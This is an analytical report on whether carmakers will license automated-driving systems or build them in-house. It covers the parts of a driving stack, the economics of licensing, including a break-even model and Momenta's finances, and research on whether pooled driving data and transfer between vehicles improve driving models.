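# Licensed or In-House: Which Automated-Driving Systems Will Carmakers Use?

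## What carmakers can license and what it would mean to win

A driving system is the software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car, together with the computer and sensors this software needs. People in the industry call it a "stack". Some carmakers have an in-house system, which means they develop and control the core software themselves. Others license a system from a supplier that sells largely the same one to several brands. The best-known suppliers are Momenta and Huawei of China, Wayve of Britain, Mobileye of Israel, and Nvidia and Waymo of the United States.

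Carmakers have always bought parts from suppliers, and few people choose a car by who made its brakes. Driving software is harder to hand over because it controls how the car behaves from second to second and keeps changing after the sale, through over-the-air updates to cars already on the road. Whether licensed systems will outcompete in-house ones is an open question. Answering it requires defining "outcompete" and also "licensed", since most cars mix bought and in-house parts.

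### The layers of a driving system

The sensors are the bottom layer. A prototype of Nissan's next driver-assistance system, due on sale in Japan in fiscal 2027, has 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, according to AutoTechInsight's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation*. Cameras pick up colour and detail, such as lane paint or a brake light. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and lidar maps their shape with laser pulses. Engineers disagree about which of these sensors a car needs. Tesla's system uses neither radar nor lidar, according to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three*.

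The readings go to an onboard computer with one or more specialised chips, where the software has four jobs. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead and a cyclist is coming up behind it. Perception turns the raw readings into a list of objects, here a stationary van and a cyclist moving at a certain speed. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, and should give a high probability that the cyclist will swing out around the van. Planning computes a path and a speed for the car, probably to hold back and then pass with room to spare. Control converts that path into a steering angle and a braking force, many times a second. Highways News' *Automated AI driving functions from Bosch and Cariad to be integrated* divides a real system in much the same way, into perception, interpretation, decision-making and action. The parts supplier Bosch wrote that system with Cariad,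 Volkswagen's software company.

A driver-monitoring system typically uses a camera in the cabin to track the driver's eyes and head, and it warns a driver who looks away from the road for too long.

The last layer is in data centres, where engineers train the software on recorded driving. Bosch and Cariad ran a dedicated fleet of data-collection cars and also put recording equipment into vehicles belonging to logistics firms, leasing companies and service fleets. There were up to 1,500 of these additional vehicles, according to Volkswagen Group. One purpose was to capture "corner cases", situations so rare that a small test fleet might never encounter them.

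In older designs, engineers built perception, prediction, planning and control as separate modules and wrote many of the rules by hand. Much of the industry is now moving to the end-to-end model, a neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions with few hand-written rules. CARIAD's *Volkswagen Group China Accelerates L3 and L4 Development* (2026) describes it as one AI system for the whole driving task, "from raw sensor input through complex decisions on the road". The full network may be too big for a car, so Wayve (2026) trains a large "foundation model" on driving from more than 70 countries and then distils it by training a smaller network to reproduce what the large one does. The smaller network runs on the car's computer.

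A carmaker can buy many of these layers separately, and Volkswagen has bought several. It takes chips from Qualcomm for automated driving and infotainment, according to CARIAD's *Volkswagen Group and Qualcomm partner for next-gen driving experiences* (2026). Cariad uses TomTom's maps as an additional layer beside the sensors, according to ERTICO. Gasgoo's *From Price Shocks to Self-Reliance* (2026) reports that in China the group has even ordered a driving chip from a rival carmaker, XPeng. Suppliers also bundle layers. Qualcomm and Wayve, for example, offer carmakers a chip and an end-to-end driving model that already work together (Qualcomm, 2026).

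Selling a single layer has its own risks. The chipmaker MediaTek and the parts maker Denso spent millions on a driver-assistance chip designed for Toyota, but Toyota may not buy it, Kothari reports in *Toyota Could Walk Away From A Self-Driving Chip* (December 2026), drawing on *Nikkei Asia*.

End-to-end models make it harder for a carmaker to license only part of a driving system. When perception and planning are separate modules, a carmaker can in principle buy one and write the other. A single trained network can't be split this way, so the carmaker must take the whole network or build around it. Nissan's new system, for example, pairs Wayve's software with Nissan's own lidar-based perception technology. Wayve's software also doesn't rely on high-definition maps, so a carmaker that licenses it doesn't need to buy them for that purpose.

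### Levels of automation

The industry grades driving systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a certain part of a city in tolerable weather. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers without a driver.

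The most advanced Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel in some traffic, provided they stay attentive (Vimal, 2026, *Cariad and Bosch end autonomous driving software partnership*), so hands-free driving doesn't necessarily mean a system is Level 3. The difference is that Level 3 lets drivers look away from the road. Liability changes too. According to S&P Global, the driver is responsible at Level 2 and the manufacturer is responsible from Level 3 upwards.

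Carmakers keep adding abilities to Level 2 systems without crossing that line, and they market the results as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", labels that do not exist on SAE's scale. The most demanding version is urban NOA ("navigate on autopilot"), in which the car follows a planned route along city streets, with their junctions, scooters and pedestrians, while the driver supervises. Carizon, which Volkswagen set up in China with the chip and software firm Horizon Robotics, delivered NOA for highways by the end of 2025. Its urban version went into series production in 2026, according to CARIAD.

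Level 3 has fared worse. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both launched eyes-off systems in Germany for €6,000 to €7,000. These could take over only on approved motorways in good weather, and until recently only up to 60 km/h. BMW's new Level 2 system costs a fraction as much and allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h. According to S&P Global, BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's facelifted 7 Series, and Mercedes is likely to drop its own, Drive Pilot, from the S-Class and EQS. Drive Pilot was still on sale in September, according to one trade-press account. S&P Global judges that these early systems worked technically but failed commercially, and it expects Level 2+ to grow much faster than Level 3 up to 2030. So for now, licensed and in-house systems compete mostly at Level 2 in cars that private buyers can order.

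### From making everything to selling only the car

Tesla is the clearest case of a carmaker that keeps everything in-house. It develops its own driving software and improves it with data from its customers' cars. The Chinese brands BYD, Li Auto, NIO and XPeng have taken the same approach, and all four have their own driving chips. NIO has delivered more than 250,000 of its "Shenji" chips, according to Gasgoo.

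A less expensive option is to buy the chip and write the software in-house. Volvo Cars is close to doing this. In October 2026 it extended a partnership that will put Nvidia's computing into its vehicle platforms (Vimal, 2026, *Volvo Cars extends Nvidia automated driving partnership*). But the deal also covers Nvidia's AI technology, so some of the software may come from Nvidia too.

In joint development, the carmaker and the supplier write the software together. Mercedes developed the Level 2 system of its new CLA with Nvidia, and the two companies have since agreed to work on the next generation (Vimal, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz expands automated driving alliance with Nvidia*).

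Mercedes has also decided to license a complete system, although Wayve supplies only the software, which runs on the computer and sensors already in the car. Under a production agreement of September 2026, Mercedes will fit this software, the AI Driver, to future models within two years, for door-to-door assisted driving in cities and on highways. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, notes that the companies have not named a model, an automation level or a first market.

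At the far end of the range, the carmaker only sells the vehicle and has no part in the driving system. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, buys cars from manufacturers and adds its own hardware and software.

Mercedes appears twice in this range. It also has its own Level 3 system, and some of its cars in China use software from Momenta. The industry calls it multi-sourcing when one carmaker uses several driving systems at once, whether from suppliers, its own engineers or both. Headlines that place a whole company in one camp can therefore be misleading.

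The labels can also mislead. Volkswagen calls Carizon's work "in-house", but under a July 2026 agreement Carizon builds its driving model on Horizon's foundation model. Volkswagen does have "white-box" access, which normally means that its engineers can examine the inside of the model as well as receive its output. Nissan's system carries a Nissan name, ProPILOT, but its software is largely Wayve's. A useful test is which company can change how the car drives without the other's consent. By that test, Carizon is probably closer to in-house than its reliance on Horizon suggests, and ProPILOT is probably closer to licensed than its name suggests. Neither is purely one or the other, because Carizon still builds on Horizon's model and Wayve gives its customers tools to adapt its driving model to a particular brand.

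### Four meanings of winning

The simplest measure of success is the share of new cars sold with each kind of system, but that share depends on which cars are counted. A car that keeps its lane on a motorway and a car that can navigate across Shanghai are both Level 2, and a supplier might dominate sales of one type while selling little of the other.

A supplier could equip half the cars in a country and still earn very little of the profit if carmakers can use rival suppliers to push down its prices. The profit might instead stay with the carmaker, which has the relationship with the customer, or go to the company that makes everyone's chips.

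Licensed systems might also win by driving better, with fewer crashes per kilometre and fewer driver interventions. Buyers can hardly judge this from a test drive, so the safest system may not sell best.

The last measure of winning is survival, meaning whether a development programme still has a budget and a team. Cars stay in production for years, so the software can keep selling after the programme has closed.

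The alliance between Bosch and Cariad shows how widely results can differ across these measures. The two companies formed it in 2022 to write driving software for Volkswagen's brands, and about €1.5 billion went into it, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volkswagen plans to end Bosch automated-driving partnership after about €1.5 billion investment*. It lost as a programme, since the companies announced its end on 1 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen's Cariad and Bosch end autonomous driving tie-up*.

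The partnership between Bosch and Volkswagen has barely started, measured by number of cars. Both companies keep the rights to their shared work and will put it into production in cars from Volkswagen and other carmakers. Bosch says it already has orders from several manufacturers around the world.

The evidence on quality conflicts. The partners call their technology competitive, and they have an obvious interest in saying so. But the German newspaper *Bild* had earlier reported that Volkswagen wanted to leave the partnership to cut costs and become more competitive. A Cariad spokesperson quoted by Just Auto conceded that for highly developed assistance systems "the market and technology have developed differently than expected". By October, WinFuture's *Wayve gegen Nvidia* (2026) was reporting that Volkswagen had chosen Wayve after a demonstration contest and that Cariad would integrate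 the software. Making a profit would also require earning back €1.5 billion, which is a lot for driver assistance.

The same code will also count as at least partly in-house in a Volkswagen and as licensed in the cars of other brands that buy it from Bosch.

### The case for sharing a system and the case against

Those who favour shared systems argue that carmakers may not be good at designing computer systems. CleanTechnica (2026) compares these systems to batteries, which carmakers once assumed they would make themselves, as they had made engine blocks, but which most of them left to specialists ten years later. A supplier can spread development costs over many brands and learn from all their cars. Wayve says that one foundation model can serve everything from supervised driving to robotaxis, and that in 2025 its software drove in more than 500 cities without tuning for any of them. If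 that holds up in daily use, a carmaker that builds its own system is paying to duplicate something it could have bought.

Those who favor building in-house reply that the way a car drives is part of what a brand sells. If a carmaker licenses its driving system, it depends on a supplier that also serves its rivals and controls both the price and the timing of fixes. A large carmaker may also have enough data of its own. Axios counted nearly 3.2 million Teslas on American roads in spring 2026, all of which could supply data for Tesla's software. Shared software also raises a public concern, because the same fault can appear in many brands' cars at once, which engineers call a correlated failure. If only a few suppliers are left, a carmaker that wants to switch may have no alternative.

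## How licensing spreads the cost of development

A carmaker spends most of the money for a driving system before selling the first car equipped with it. Engineers have to write and train the software, record enough driving to train it on, and test it until the company is willing to use it on public roads. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* lists software development, safety validation and large-scale data collection as major costs, and notes that end-to-end models also need more computing power and simulation. Almost all of this work costs the same even if the car sells badly.

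Momenta, which listed in Hong Kong in July 2026, spent 1.87 billion yuan on research and development in 2025. According to NetEase's *Momenta's IPO*, which summarises the share prospectus, 45% went on staff, 36% on computing infrastructure, cloud storage and training platforms, and 9% on test fleets and road trials.

An extra car adds very little to development costs, because the software only has to be copied. The car also needs sensors and a computer, but it needs those whether the software is in-house or licensed. The remaining costs per car are mobile data, storage, customer support and over-the-air updates.

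The development cost per car depends mostly on how many cars it is spread over. A $1 billion programme costs $10,000 a car over 100,000 cars and $200 a car over 5 million. A supplier can reach the larger number by selling to many brands, including small ones that could never reach it alone. Each brand pays the supplier a fee per car, which has to cover part of the research and, eventually, the supplier's profit.

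### The break-even volume

Whether that is a good deal depends on how many cars the carmaker can equip. Let F be the cost of developing a system in-house and m the running cost for each car that has it. Equipping N cars then costs F + mN. With a licensed system, the carmaker pays I once, to integrate the system into its vehicles, and a fee r for each car, which makes I + rN. The two totals are equal at

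N* = (F − I) / (r − m)

Below N* cars, licensing is cheaper. Above it, in-house development is.

Suppose, for illustration, that an in-house system costs $1.5 billion to develop and $100 per car to run, while a licensed system costs $200 million to integrate and $500 per car in licence fees. The in-house system costs $1.3 billion more upfront but saves $400 per car, so the carmaker must equip 3.25 million cars to recover the extra upfront cost.

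Only cars with the system count towards that total. A carmaker that sells 2 million cars a year and puts the system in one in five of them would need just over eight years to reach it, and the original software would be badly out of date by then.

Suppose keeping an in-house system up to date also costs the carmaker $200 million a year more than maintaining a licensed one. Over five years, this adds $1 billion to the top of the fraction and raises the break-even volume to 5.75 million cars, or 1.15 million a year. The table shows the break-even volume with and without this extra cost at different licence fees, with everything else as in the example.

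| Licence fee per car | Break-even, initial development only | Break-even, with five years of continuing development |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 13 million cars | 23 million cars |
| $300 | 6.5 million | 11.5 million |
| $500 | 3.25 million | 5.75 million |
| $1,000 | 1.4 million | 2.6 million |

The break-even volume is most sensitive to the fee when the fee is low. Cutting the fee from $500 to $300 doubles the break-even volume, and cutting it by another $100, to $200, doubles it again. At $100, the in-house system would save nothing on each car and so would never break even.

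Timing also favours licensing, because a carmaker that develops its own system pays for it years before saving any licence fees. If the carmaker requires a return of 8% a year, and the savings arrive evenly over the five years after the spending, the break-even volume rises from 3.25 million cars to about 4.1 million.

The formula treats the two systems as equally good, which they may not be. A carmaker whose own system is clearly better could sell more cars or charge more for them, and that might be worth far more than the fee.

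### Estimates of the development bill

The $1.5 billion in the example matches the upper estimate for developing a highway Level 3 system in Reuters' *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving* (2026). That is roughly double the estimate for a Level 2 system that can also work on city streets. Reuters credits the figures to a recent survey of industry players by the consultancy McKinsey, evidently *Where to next?*. They are therefore the opinions of people in the industry, and nobody has audited them against what a company actually spent.

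Level 3 cars cost more than Level 2 cars partly because they need more redundancy, according to IEA's *Autonomous vehicles*. A Level 3 car has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over, even if a component fails, so it needs backups that a Level 2 car can do without.

These estimates are uncertain. In McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, an earlier round of the survey, respondents estimated the cost of developing highway Level 3 at more than $2 billion and robotaxis at more than $5 billion. The newer survey puts robotaxis at more than $3 billion, yet it reports that expected costs have risen since the last round. The discrepancy probably arises because the newer robotaxi figure covers software, while the older figures cover all investment up to the first commercial launch. If the $1.5 billion estimate for Level 3 also covers only software, the full cost is higher.

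Level 2 matters more at present because most of the competition is there. Halving the $1.5 billion figure to $750 million lowers the break-even volume in the example from 3.25 million cars to about 1.4 million. But $750 million may be too low. The abandoned alliance between Bosch and Cariad cost about €1.5 billion, and Volkswagen still looked for software from another company.

On these numbers, Level 3 looks like a worse candidate for in-house development, because it costs about twice as much and the cost would probably be spread over fewer cars. In McKinsey's newer survey, 49% of the experts expected the mass market for private cars to centre on advanced Level 2 functions by 2035, while 39% expected Level 3 or higher. Reuters reported that Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, shelved its own Level 3 programme because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about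 demand.

Development may be getting cheaper. About a third of McKinsey's experts thought end-to-end learning would cut costs by 10% to 20%, and roughly another third expected larger savings, although the experts also worried about the price of data centres and data collection. Nvidia now offers carmakers a package called Alpamayo, with AI models, simulation software and datasets. A KPMG partner says in Business Insider's *Why Automakers Aren’t Licensing Tesla Full Self-Driving Software* that it reduces the cost and time of training a driving system.

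A 20% cut in development cost would lower the break-even volume in the original example to 2.5 million cars. However, suppliers can use the same methods and tools. If they pass on the savings as lower fees, the break-even volume rises again, and based on the table, it could rise a lot.

### Momenta's accounts

Momenta is a good test of whether sharing works as the theory suggests, because driving systems are almost its whole business. It charges carmakers development fees for adapting its system to a new model before production, then a licence fee for each car once the model is on sale. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from NetEase and DoNews' summary of the prospectus, *Momenta招股书拆解* (2026), and those for 2026 come from Momenta's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

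| RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 743 | 1,325 | 2,413 | 1,602 |
| Licence revenue | 23 | about 290 | 968 | 607 |
| Gross margin | 17.5% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Research and development | 1,281 | 1,508 | 1,869 | 1,163 |
| Reported loss | 2,570 | 3,206 | 3,458 | 16,537 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,093 | 959 | 303 | 14 |

The licence revenue for 2024 is an estimate based on 26 models in production, at an average of RMB11.2 million per model. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, before subtracting research and overheads.

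In 2023, only eight car models with Momenta's system were in production, and nearly all of Momenta's revenue came from development fees. By the end of 2025 there were 68, and annual licence revenue had grown 42-fold. Total revenue more than tripled over the period, while the direct cost of earning it rose only from RMB613 million to RMB686 million. DoNews attributes this to the near-zero cost of supplying the system for one more car, since Momenta has already paid for the research.

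The shift from development work to licences can explain only part of the jump in gross margin, though NetEase attributes all of it to that shift. Even if licences cost Momenta nothing to deliver, the margin on its development work must have risen from about 15% in 2023 to more than 50% in 2025. Momenta credits experience from earlier projects and a common software platform that it can fit to different vehicles. Adapting the system to one more model has thus become much cheaper, which is a second saving from scale on top of the shared research.

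Momenta's reported losses mostly reflect an accounting rule. Before the listing, the company had to count its preferred shares as a liability, which grew as the company became more valuable. The increase accounts for RMB16.3 billion of the loss in the first half of 2026. Those shares have since become ordinary shares, so the charge won't recur.

Momenta's adjusted loss of RMB14 million for the first half of 2026 makes the business look a little better than it is. Gross profit of RMB1,173 million just covered research spending, which it had not done in any of the three previous years. But sales and administration cost another RMB430 million, so the business lost about RMB420 million. The adjusted loss is smaller because it counts RMB236 million in interest, grants and investment gains, and leaves out listing expenses and the shares Momenta gives to staff. Momenta warns in its prospectus that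 it may not turn a profit for the foreseeable future, according to The Next Web's *Self-driving firm Momenta opens $752mn Hong Kong IPO*.

Still, licensing does spread the cost of development. Momenta added about 321,000 cars in the first half of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, while its research spending grew by 19%. Its research spending per added car therefore fell from roughly RMB5,600 to RMB3,600. The added cars came from 26 carmakers, each of which would otherwise need its own research budget.

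The development cost per car rises if customers leave. Momenta's largest customer provided 21.6% of its revenue in 2025, or about RMB520 million. If that carmaker took its driving software in-house, most of Momenta's research costs would remain and be spread over fewer cars.

### What a licence costs per car

The accounts also allow a rough estimate of the licence fee. Momenta's licence revenue of RMB607 million in the first half of 2026, divided by 321,000 new cars, gives about RMB1,890 a car, or about $280 at the exchange rate in Yicai Global's *Major NOA Supplier Momenta Files for Hong Kong IPO*. For the first half of 2025 the result is about RMB2,075, so the average fee fell by 9% in a year. Lower prices or a larger share of cheap cars with simpler systems could explain the fall.

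A separate count implies a similar fee. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, cited by Internet Info Agency (2026), found about 414,000 cars with Momenta's urban system in the first 11 months of 2025. Scaling that count up to a full year gives a fee of about RMB2,140, which should be slightly too high because the count omits cars that have only Momenta's highway system.

The fee is less than half of what carmakers pay Momenta. Momenta earned RMB995 million from development fees in the first half of 2026. These fees count as part of the integration cost in the break-even formula. At the end of 2025, Momenta had 34 unfinished development contracts worth RMB2.8 billion in total, according to NetEase, or about $12 million each. A carmaker also has to count the work of its own engineers, but the $200 million in the example would pay for about 16 such contracts.

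If the fee is $280 and Level 2 development costs $750 million, with the other numbers unchanged, the break-even volume is about 3.1 million cars. Continuing development is harder to pay for. Momenta's research cost about $270 million in 2025. A carmaker that spent the same amount and saved $180 on each car would have to equip 1.5 million cars a year to cover that spending, before recovering any of the initial investment. Only the largest groups could hope to equip that many. Momenta's research also covers robotaxis and delivery vans, so a carmaker that wanted only Level 2 could spend less.

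But today's fee may be too low to last. To cover its operating loss through licence fees alone, at its volume in the first half of 2026, Momenta would have needed to charge about RMB1,300 more per car. That would raise the fee to around $470 and cut the break-even volume for Level 2 from 3.1 million cars to 1.5 million. Momenta might avoid such an increase by growing, as it has so far. Whether it could impose one depends on how many rivals it has. Fees outside China could also be quite different. A carmaker that gives up its own software because licences are cheap therefore risks paying more for them later.

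### What Stellantis and Ford expect to save

In May 2026, Stellantis announced that it would put Wayve's software into its STLA AutoDrive platform, with a first product due in North America in 2028. Its chief executive, Antonio Filosa, said in Turin on 9 October that the partnership could reduce both the cost and the development time of advanced driver assistance. *Stellantis et Wayve* (Tessier, 2026), which draws on Reuters, includes no figure for the savings.

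Filosa argued that Stellantis sells so many cars that, if enough of them have hands-free driving, the volume should bring down the cost of the technology. Stellantis therefore expects its own volume to help lower the fee. That is plausible, given that volume has lowered Momenta's costs. Stellantis would also help make the system cheaper for Nissan and Mercedes, which use Wayve as well.

The claim about time is harder to assess. Tessier reports that development at Stellantis currently takes about 24 months and that Filosa wants partners to help shorten it. But S&P Global's *Stellantis bets €60 billion on scale, tech and tough choices* gives 24 months as a target for developing a whole vehicle, down from as many as 40, so the number probably doesn't describe driving software. In Stellantis's announcement, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the two teams had a prototype running in less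 than two months, which suggests that a first integration is quick. Testing and production engineering take much longer, as the 2028 launch date shows.

By contrast, Doug Field, Ford's head of electric vehicles, digital products and design, wrote in January that the company's own driver-assistance technology costs 30% less than a supplier's would and can do much more (Ford, 2026). If that saving applied to the whole cost of a driving system, it would seriously weaken the case for licensing.

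Other accounts of the same announcement use a different baseline. A newspaper report carried by ArcaMax describes the 30% as an expected reduction in the cost of hands-off Level 2 driving. *Ford’s AI voice assistant is coming later this year, L3 driving in 2028* reports Ford's Sammy Omari as saying that the new system costs about 30% less than today's hands-free system, after the team examined every sensor, software component and computing unit. A saving against Ford's present system equals a saving against suppliers only if Ford buys most of that system from them.

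Omari's version also indicates that the 30% figure covers the cost of the equipment and software in each car. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it includes the cost of Ford's development teams. The figure therefore concerns the denominator of the break-even formula and leaves out the numerator, which contains the high cost of in-house development. It is also a forecast, since Ford plans to introduce the new hardware and software from 2027.

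Some of the saving may come from combining hardware, regardless of who writes the driving software. Ford is putting infotainment, driver assistance, audio and networking in a single module about half the previous size. A carmaker could in principle do the same and still license the driving software, much as Mercedes will run Wayve's software on a computer already in the car.

Ford's engineers would answer that the pieces are hard to separate. Paul Costa, Ford's head of electrical engineering, told Business Insider that the company couldn't achieve this integration with so many suppliers. Steve Man, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said there that the software, the sensors and the parts that move the car have to communicate, and that integrating them in-house is cheaper than coordinating several suppliers. This is a good argument against buying each piece from a different company, but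 a weaker one against using a supplier that delivers the chip and the software already working together.

Ford could still be right about its own case. Suppose, for illustration, that a hands-free system from suppliers costs $1,500 a car, including hardware. A 30% saving would then be $450 a car, and Ford would recover an extra $550 million of development after about 1.2 million cars. It already has that many on the road with BlueCruise, its current hands-free system, though getting there took several years. Continuing development at $200 million a year would use up the savings from about 440,000 more cars every year.

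## Whether pooled driving data makes a shared system better

Sharing a driving system spreads its cost and may also improve it. A supplier that serves ten brands could use driving data from all ten, so its system might drive better than one that a single brand builds alone. An in-house system would then be worse even if the carmaker could easily afford to develop it.

### How pooling is supposed to work

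Suppose a mattress slides off a trailer on a motorway, and the driver of a car with a licensed Level 2 system swerves around it. The car saves a clip of the seconds before and after the swerve and uploads it. The supplier's engineers look for similar clips from other cars, add them all to the training data and train a new version of the model. Once that version passes its tests, every brand that licenses the system can release it in an over-the-air update. Cars that have never come across a mattress should then handle one better.

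Pooling should help most with rare situations. Take one that occurs once in 100 million km. A brand with 100,000 equipped cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would meet it about 15 times a year. Ten such brands would together meet it about 150 times, giving engineers some examples to train on and others to keep for testing.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers often summarise the benefit of more data in a scaling law. In its simplest form, a model's error is proportional to D^(−b), where D is the amount of training data and b is a number estimated from experiments. Pooling data from ten equal fleets gives ten times the data of one, which cuts the error by about 21% if b is 0.1 and by about half if b is 0.3. Small differences in b matter a great deal, because halving the error at b = 0.1 would take about a thousand times the data.

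In this simple form, enough data would eventually bring the error close to zero. Real models usually approach a floor, partly because traffic is unpredictable: no amount of data will reveal whether the driver ahead, who hasn't signalled, is about to turn. A more realistic law is

error = floor + A × D^(−b)

where A is a constant. The exponent now applies only to the part of the error above the floor. A model can therefore have a high b and still gain little from more data, if most of its remaining error is floor.

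### What Nvidia and Waymo measured

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a simple end-to-end model on ten datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The recordings came from more than ten countries. The model had to predict the car's path over the next three seconds from camera images, the car's current motion and a navigation command. The error was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

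The fitted exponent was about 0.4, higher than either value in the example. But at 8,192 hours, the floor made up about 93% of the remaining error. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. The table applies their fit to ten fleets of equal size, and repeats the calculation for different fleet sizes.

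| Assumption | Cut in error from pooling ten fleets |
|---|---|
| No floor, b = 0.1 | 21% |
| No floor, b = 0.3 | 50% |
| Nvidia's fit, 16 hours per fleet | 27% |
| Nvidia's fit, 1,024 hours per fleet | 8% |
| Nvidia's fit, 8,192 hours per fleet | 4% |

The floor is itself an estimate, so the result should also be checked without it. In the last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, the measured error fell from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. A law with no floor fits that drop if b is just under 0.04, and ten times the data would then cut the error by about 8%. With or without a floor, pooling helps small datasets far more than large ones.

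The model was also small. With a larger image-processing network, it needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the accuracy that the smaller network reached with 8,192. The model's size therefore explains some of the apparent floor, and a carmaker with a modest fleet could make up for some of the missing data by using a bigger network, provided the car's computer can run it.

Waymo used about 55 times as much driving, 447,000 hours from its own cars, to train 84 models of different sizes (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The models received the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, rather than camera images. They had to predict how up to eight road users, including Waymo's car, would move over the next 11 seconds.

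The error again fell towards a floor, this time as a power law in the total amount of computation used in training. The researchers increased data and model size together, so their law doesn't give a separate b for data. They also couldn't tell whether the floor came from traffic itself or from their limited data and simplified inputs.

In Waymo's experiments, the best driving model for a given amount of training compute was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data, which suggests that data is unusually valuable in driving. But making good use of more data also takes more compute. The best dataset size grew as compute to the power of 0.44. By that rule, a supplier that pools ten fleets should use about 190 times as much compute for training, although the margin of error on the exponent gives a range of about 100 to 430 times. A supplier that can't afford that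 much compute will benefit less from pooling.

Waymo's researchers recorded only trained safety drivers, for the sake of quality. A supplier that collects data from customers' cars also records tailgating and late braking, which it has to filter out.

Newer work suggests that a model's design affects how soon the gains from more data shrink. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that outputs a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner, which learns to generate a range of plausible paths, kept improving at a steady rate up to the study's largest dataset. If that holds for production systems, Nvidia's figures understate what a modern supplier could gain from pooling data.

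Total hours may also be the wrong measure. Naumann and colleagues' data was 92% lane keeping, and another hour of lane keeping teaches a model very little. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones. This is the best argument for a large pool, since it has more rare clips to choose from. But a single carmaker can also collect rare scenarios by having its cars upload only unusual events.

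### Whether lower error has meant fewer crashes

The errors above come from open-loop tests, in which a model predicts what a human driver did in a recording but doesn't control the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each mistake changes the situation it faces next. If the car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it ends up in a position that careful human drivers rarely get into, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover.

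Naumann and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the drivable area increased until the model had 256 hours of training data, then stayed at around 1 km. Another 32-fold increase in data improved the predictions but not the driving. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites the study as showing closed-loop gains as well, but those gains stopped at 256 hours. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng et al., 2024) likewise found a power law in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones.

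Waymo's models, by contrast, had fewer failures in simulated driving as training compute rose, and the trend resembled the one for prediction error. Baniodeh and colleagues think their result differs partly because they changed the scale of one simple model, whereas many earlier studies compared models of different designs. However, they counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A model could therefore score better by becoming less hesitant, even if it caused just as many collisions.

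*Lao Siji* (2026), a November study that adapts an open-source Level 2 system to city driving, reports that open-loop benchmark scores reflect closed-loop ability only weakly. The closed-loop results in these studies all come from simulators. None of the studies compares crash rates on real roads before and after a model received more data, so the claim that pooled data prevents crashes is plausible but still lacks direct evidence.

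### Moving a model from one car to another

Pooling data across brands is also difficult because a supplier's customers sell cars with different cameras, brakes and dimensions, and a model trained in one car may drive another badly. Neither Nvidia nor Waymo tested this, and Waymo's data all came from its own vehicle platform.

At an event in Turin in October 2026, Wayve and Stellantis showed supervised hands-free driving in prototypes of two very different cars, the Fiat 500e (a small electric city car) and the Maserati Grecale (a premium SUV). The companies say that fitting Wayve's software took less than four weeks per car and needed no code specific to either (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). They had already tested the software in a Jeep Grand Cherokee. Carscoops' *Fiat And Maserati Introduce Level 2++ Hands-Free Driving Prototypes* (2026) reports that Wayve relies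 mainly on cameras, supported by radar, and that carmakers can add lidar.

Four weeks is quick, and it supports the claim that one model can be made to work in dissimilar cars. But neither account gives the distance driven or how often the driver had to intervene. The demonstration also didn't test whether data from one car improves how the model drives the other. To test that, engineers would have to train the model with and without the Maserati's recordings and compare how well each version drives the Fiat.

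Academic experiments show that a driving model can do badly in vehicles it hasn't been adapted to. In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) tested an end-to-end model trained in a simulated Lincoln saloon. It scored above 80 out of 100 in the Lincoln, but averaged 19 across one set of 27 other simulated vehicles and 29 across another set of 31. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

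Oh and Park next gave the model a description of each vehicle, including its mass, size, wheelbase and engine torque. They retrained the part that chooses the path, using examples from the 27 vehicles, and left the part that interprets the scene unchanged. The average rose to 78 in those vehicles and to 63 in the 31 that the model had never driven. Most of what the model had learned was evidently transferable, and it had only lacked information about the car it was driving. The initial collapse probably exaggerates the problem for a real supplier, because the experiment used one fixed controller for steering and braking, which a carmaker would normally tune for each vehicle type.

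Other researchers have proposed a similar remedy. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) separates what the model learns about its own car from what it learns about the surroundings, and reports better driving in simulated cars with varying dynamics. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) describes a single model meant to identify the chassis as it drives and to work in vehicles from microcars to buses.

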